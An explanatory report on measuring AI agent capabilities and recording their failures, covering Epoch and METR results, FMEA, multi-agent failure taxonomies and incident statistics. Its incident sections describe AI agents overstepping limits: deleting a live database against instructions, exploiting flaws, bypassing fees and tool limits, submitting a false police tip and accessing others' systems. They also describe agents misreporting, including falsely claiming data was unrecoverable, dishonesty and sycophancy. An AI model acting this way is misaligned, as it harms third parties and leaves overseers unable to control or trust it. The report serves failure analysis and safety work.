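In November 2026, METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are getting better at work relevant to AI research and that this progress is getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that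 need judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's data greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam compares projected 80% horizons with horizons from internal use at OpenAI and Google. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, the projected horizons come from converting models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR's units, not from METR's own measurements. The gap therefore combines any error in that conversion with the difference between test tasks and real ones, and doesn't show how much each contributes.

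Epoch AI tests models more directly, on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and Epoch applies the same standards to models as to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

A month later, Hong reported results for six recent models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capability index. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points in one release and OpenAI's didn't improve at all. A newer version or a higher rank on a general index therefore doesn't guarantee better work on a particular job.

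None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so letting them check their own work would be risky.

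A model can average 82% without fully completing any task, because each piece of work can fall short in a single respect. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time.

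## Failures in use and how they are recorded

Epoch's staff graded models on tasks they had chosen themselves, and they knew what good work looked like. In ordinary use, models fail on tasks that no tester chose, often with nobody watching. What anyone can learn from such a failure depends on what the operator recorded.

### What a failure record needs

A useful record lets someone else reproduce the failure, judge how much it matters and check whether a fix worked. It contains:

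- **Model version and settings.** These include the instructions, the available tools, the temperature and the reasoning effort. A change to any of them can cause a failure or remove it.
- **The full input and action log.** This covers everything the model read and did, not just its final answer.
- **The trigger.** This is the smallest change to the input or surroundings that makes the failure appear or disappear.
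- **Recurrence.** Three failures in 20 reruns call for a different response than 20 in 20.
- **Severity.** The record should give both the harm that occurred and the harm that could have followed.
- **Detection.** This means who or what noticed the failure, and how long that took.
- **Changes.** These are the fixes, with the results of reruns afterwards.

The log has to cover the whole run because, as Pan and colleagues point out, an agent can reach a right answer through unsafe actions, or behave well by handing a task it can't finish to a person. They want the log to include changes to the agent's memory, permission checks, human interventions and attempts at recovery. Error messages alone are not enough, since *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal.

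Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. The average is hard to measure when most violations are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 violations in 1,000 cost $10 each and the other costs $1 million. The true average is about $1,010, but a sample of 100 violations has a 90% chance of including only $10 violations, so its average would be $10.

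The record of changes matters because the best fix may lie outside the model. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database from a project by the software investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it not to change anything. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which also protects against mistakes by later models.

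### Ranking failures in advance

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for deciding which failures to prevent first. A team lists the ways each part of a system could fail, with the causes and effects, and scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales: how severe the effect is, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how likely existing checks are to miss it. In the traditional version, the team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The table shows an example for an invented customer-service agent.

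| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States an outdated refund policy | 5 | 6 | 7 | 210 |
| Refunds the wrong customer | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| Deletes customer records | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Replies in the wrong format | 2 | 8 | 1 | 16 |

The deletion of customer records comes third, although it is by far the worst outcome. The scores are rankings, so a severity of 10 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 5, and multiplying them can push a rare catastrophe down the list. A 2019 handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the multiplication with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight.

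Pan and colleagues' version for AI lists 12 broad failure modes with their causes, warning signs and controls, but gives no scores. For unsafe actions, the causes include unclear procedures and excessive permissions, one warning sign is an attempted destructive tool call, and the controls include human confirmation and a way to undo the action. They also sort failures into four levels, all of which can be involved in one incident: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the wider network of agents and people.

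FMEA works best when engineers can list nearly all the failure modes and estimate how often each occurs. A valve can fail in only a few ways, but a general-purpose model accepts any text and may have dozens of tools. A broad entry such as "unsafe action" covers many failures but gives testers little idea of what to try. A list of specific entries will have gaps, and engineers can't reliably estimate how often the missing failures occur.

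An agent's possible actions are easier to list than every reason it might take them. A team can therefore identify the actions that can't be undone, such as sending a message or making a payment, and require confirmation for each one whatever the cause.

### Building a list of failures from logs

Researchers can also read the logs of real runs and group the failures they find. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, did this for multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task. They built their taxonomy in three stages:

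1. Six experts read 150 runs from five systems without a list prepared in advance, and noted failures until further reading turned up no new kinds. This took each of them more than 20 hours.
2. Three annotators independently labelled five runs, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, with 15 runs in all.
3. OpenAI's o1 model used the finished definitions to label 1,642 runs from seven systems.

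The result was 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | Share of recorded failures | Most common failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), not following the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
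| Checking the work | 24% | Checking it wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares of the 14 modes add up to 100%, so they are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. They don't show which modes do the most damage. Repeating a step may only waste time, while a faulty check can let a useless program through. In one example, a chess program passed the system's checks because it compiled, although it had bugs and nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

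Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of labels but would agree on 80% by chance, κ is 0.5. It was 0.88 among the human annotators and 0.77 between o1 and the annotators. O1 was 94% accurate, but most failure modes are absent from most runs, and the published error rates imply that a judge that never reported a failure would have been about 84% accurate. O1 missed 23% of the failures that people had labelled, and 17% of the failures it reported were not among the human labels.

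The human score also comes from a few runs and from annotators who had just settled their disagreements. It shows that people can learn to apply the categories in the same way, but not that new annotators would do so without practice.

Other studies found less agreement. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 cases and all chose the same set of categories in only 52% of them, with a kappa of 0.57. *MAESTRO* found that model judges could disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same output and the same correct answer. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators agreed more on which agent had caused a failure than on which step had. Before discussion, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. A small difference between two systems' failure profiles may therefore come from the labelling.

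The shares also depend on the system's design. On the same programming tasks, the MetaGPT system had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories, but 1.56 times as many failures in checking the work. Cemri and colleagues report that adding a check against the task's overall aim improved ChatDev's success rate by 15.6% with the same underlying model. They expect many of these failures to remain if only the models improve. The experiment supports the claim that design matters, but it used GPT-4o, so it can't show how many failures would remain with the models of late 2026.

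### How complete a taxonomy can be

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested how many logs it takes to find every kind of failure in a collection. Its 3,211 failed runs contain 26 specific failure modes in 11 broader groups. Random samples of 50 runs contained all 11 groups but only 81% of the specific modes on average. Samples of 500 runs contained 95% of the specific modes, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%. The modes that took the largest samples to find included sycophancy, in which an agent agrees with another to please it.

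A few dozen logs can therefore be enough for a rough classification, but not for a list of rare failures. The full collection contains all 26 modes by definition, so the test can't show whether a 27th exists. Turing's method can estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If three failure modes each appear exactly once among 150 recorded failures, that chance is about 3/150, or 2%, assuming the next failure comes from the same systems and tasks.

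*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep some information private. Some of their failure modes were missing from Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy. Three modes in that taxonomy, including the loss of conversation history, did not arise, because they apply only to agents that share one process.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

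Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real systems. The models ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. One form was a tip to the Philadelphia police about a real unsolved murder. The table presents the main facts as a failure record, drawing on Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

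| Entry | Published facts |
|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Settings | An automated test on live websites, with instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive" |
| Input and actions | Anthropic told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected pages. On July 18, 2026, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description |
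| Trigger | A police page with a form asking for information about a murder |
| Recurrence | No rate |
| Severity | The police system marked the tip as spam, and no person reviewed it |
| Detection | Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28 and told the police on October 7 |
| Changes | Anthropic ended that test, began changing its training and cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations |

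The largest gap in the record is how often these failures recur. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. However, Claude submitted forms more than once. In a related test, it was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but it submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. Novaknown also relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

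The cause is also uncertain. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation fits the attempts to get around a fee better than it fits the tip, since the listed instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic also says Claude seems to have been producing example content. If so, an instruction never to submit a form might have prevented the tip, but not the submissions by a model that expected another page. Software that blocks submissions would have stopped both.

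Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. The tip did little harm, but that was because of the police department's spam filter and review rules, not any safeguard of Anthropic's. If it had reached detectives, it could have wasted their time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. An entry that recorded only the actual harm would understate how serious this failure was.

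The police were unaware of the tip for 81 days and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip either for the first 72 days. Its review of old transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests and reached lower-risk tests later. This order was a reasonable ranking of risks, but it helped to delay the discovery. Monitoring during the test could have revealed the tip sooner. Anthropic then took nine days to notify the police. It says it told them as soon as it had finished its technical review, but it had shut the test down on the day it found the tip. A rule to notify affected parties before completing the review would have shortened those nine days.

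### Why incident counts don't show a trend

Incident databases collect cases like this one, mostly from the press and from companies' own disclosures. The number of reports they receive depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

The next table shows an invented model that becomes twice as reliable while reports of its failures increase tenfold.

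| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share reported | 2% | 4% |
| Incident reports | 20 | 200 |

An incident database usually contains only the failures that were reported. Developers seldom publish the number of uses, and the share of failures reported changes with press interest, legal duties and how hard companies look. The press covers a false murder tip but not thousands of wrong dates in spreadsheets. Pan and colleagues consider a registry of agent incidents useful for finding similar cases, but not for estimating failure rates.

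Even when a company publishes the number of runs it searched, the failure rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, or one in 47,000. That scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases as severe, which puts the rate at four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million.

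The first rate is more informative because those transcripts came from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, while the wider scan deliberately included many runs with little chance of such an incident. Neither rate applies to customer use, because the four incidents happened without the usual safeguards, in tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet.

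The rate was much higher in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). This test deliberately allowed internet access, had no cyber safeguards, and counted a different set of actions, so the difference in rates does not show whether Mythos 5 is less reliable than earlier models.

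### Records that give a rate

Self-driving cars offer a better example. Companies testing them in California had to report both the miles they drove and their disengagements, the times when a car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
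| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with fewer than 100,000 for Zoox. Only Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Waymo's apparent improvement could easily be chance, because its monthly figures varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements happened independently, so the margin of error should be wider. A standard analysis, which assumes independence, puts the improvement close to statistical significance.

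Disengagement records can show whether a system is improving, which a list of incidents can't. They are an imperfect measure of safety, because a disengagement is not a crash and a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. Pan and colleagues suggest recording task-hours or tool calls for AI agents in the same way, but they know of no long-running public record of this kind.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of an Anthropic system card, gives failure rates from the company's monitoring of its language model Claude Mythos Preview. The model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates include only the cases that the monitoring detected. The chance of a failure during a task can also be higher than the rate per completion, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions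 in one task. At 0.01% per completion, a task with 200 independent completions would have about a 2% chance of at least one failure.

### What users report

Surveys can include everyday failures that never reach an incident database. In Anthropic's study of more than 80,000 people, unreliability was the most cited concern about AI. The sample is large enough to show that this concern is common among people like the participants. But they were Claude users who chose to answer, and surveying more such users wouldn't show whether the concern is equally common among other people.

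The result also doesn't give a failure rate. People may mention unreliability after one serious mistake, after many small ones, or after reading about other people's. Users also can't report errors they never noticed, and Zhou and colleagues found that people often accepted wrong answers. Anthropic could track whether concern was rising by asking the same questions every year. But concern could rise even as models made fewer mistakes, if people trusted them with more important work.
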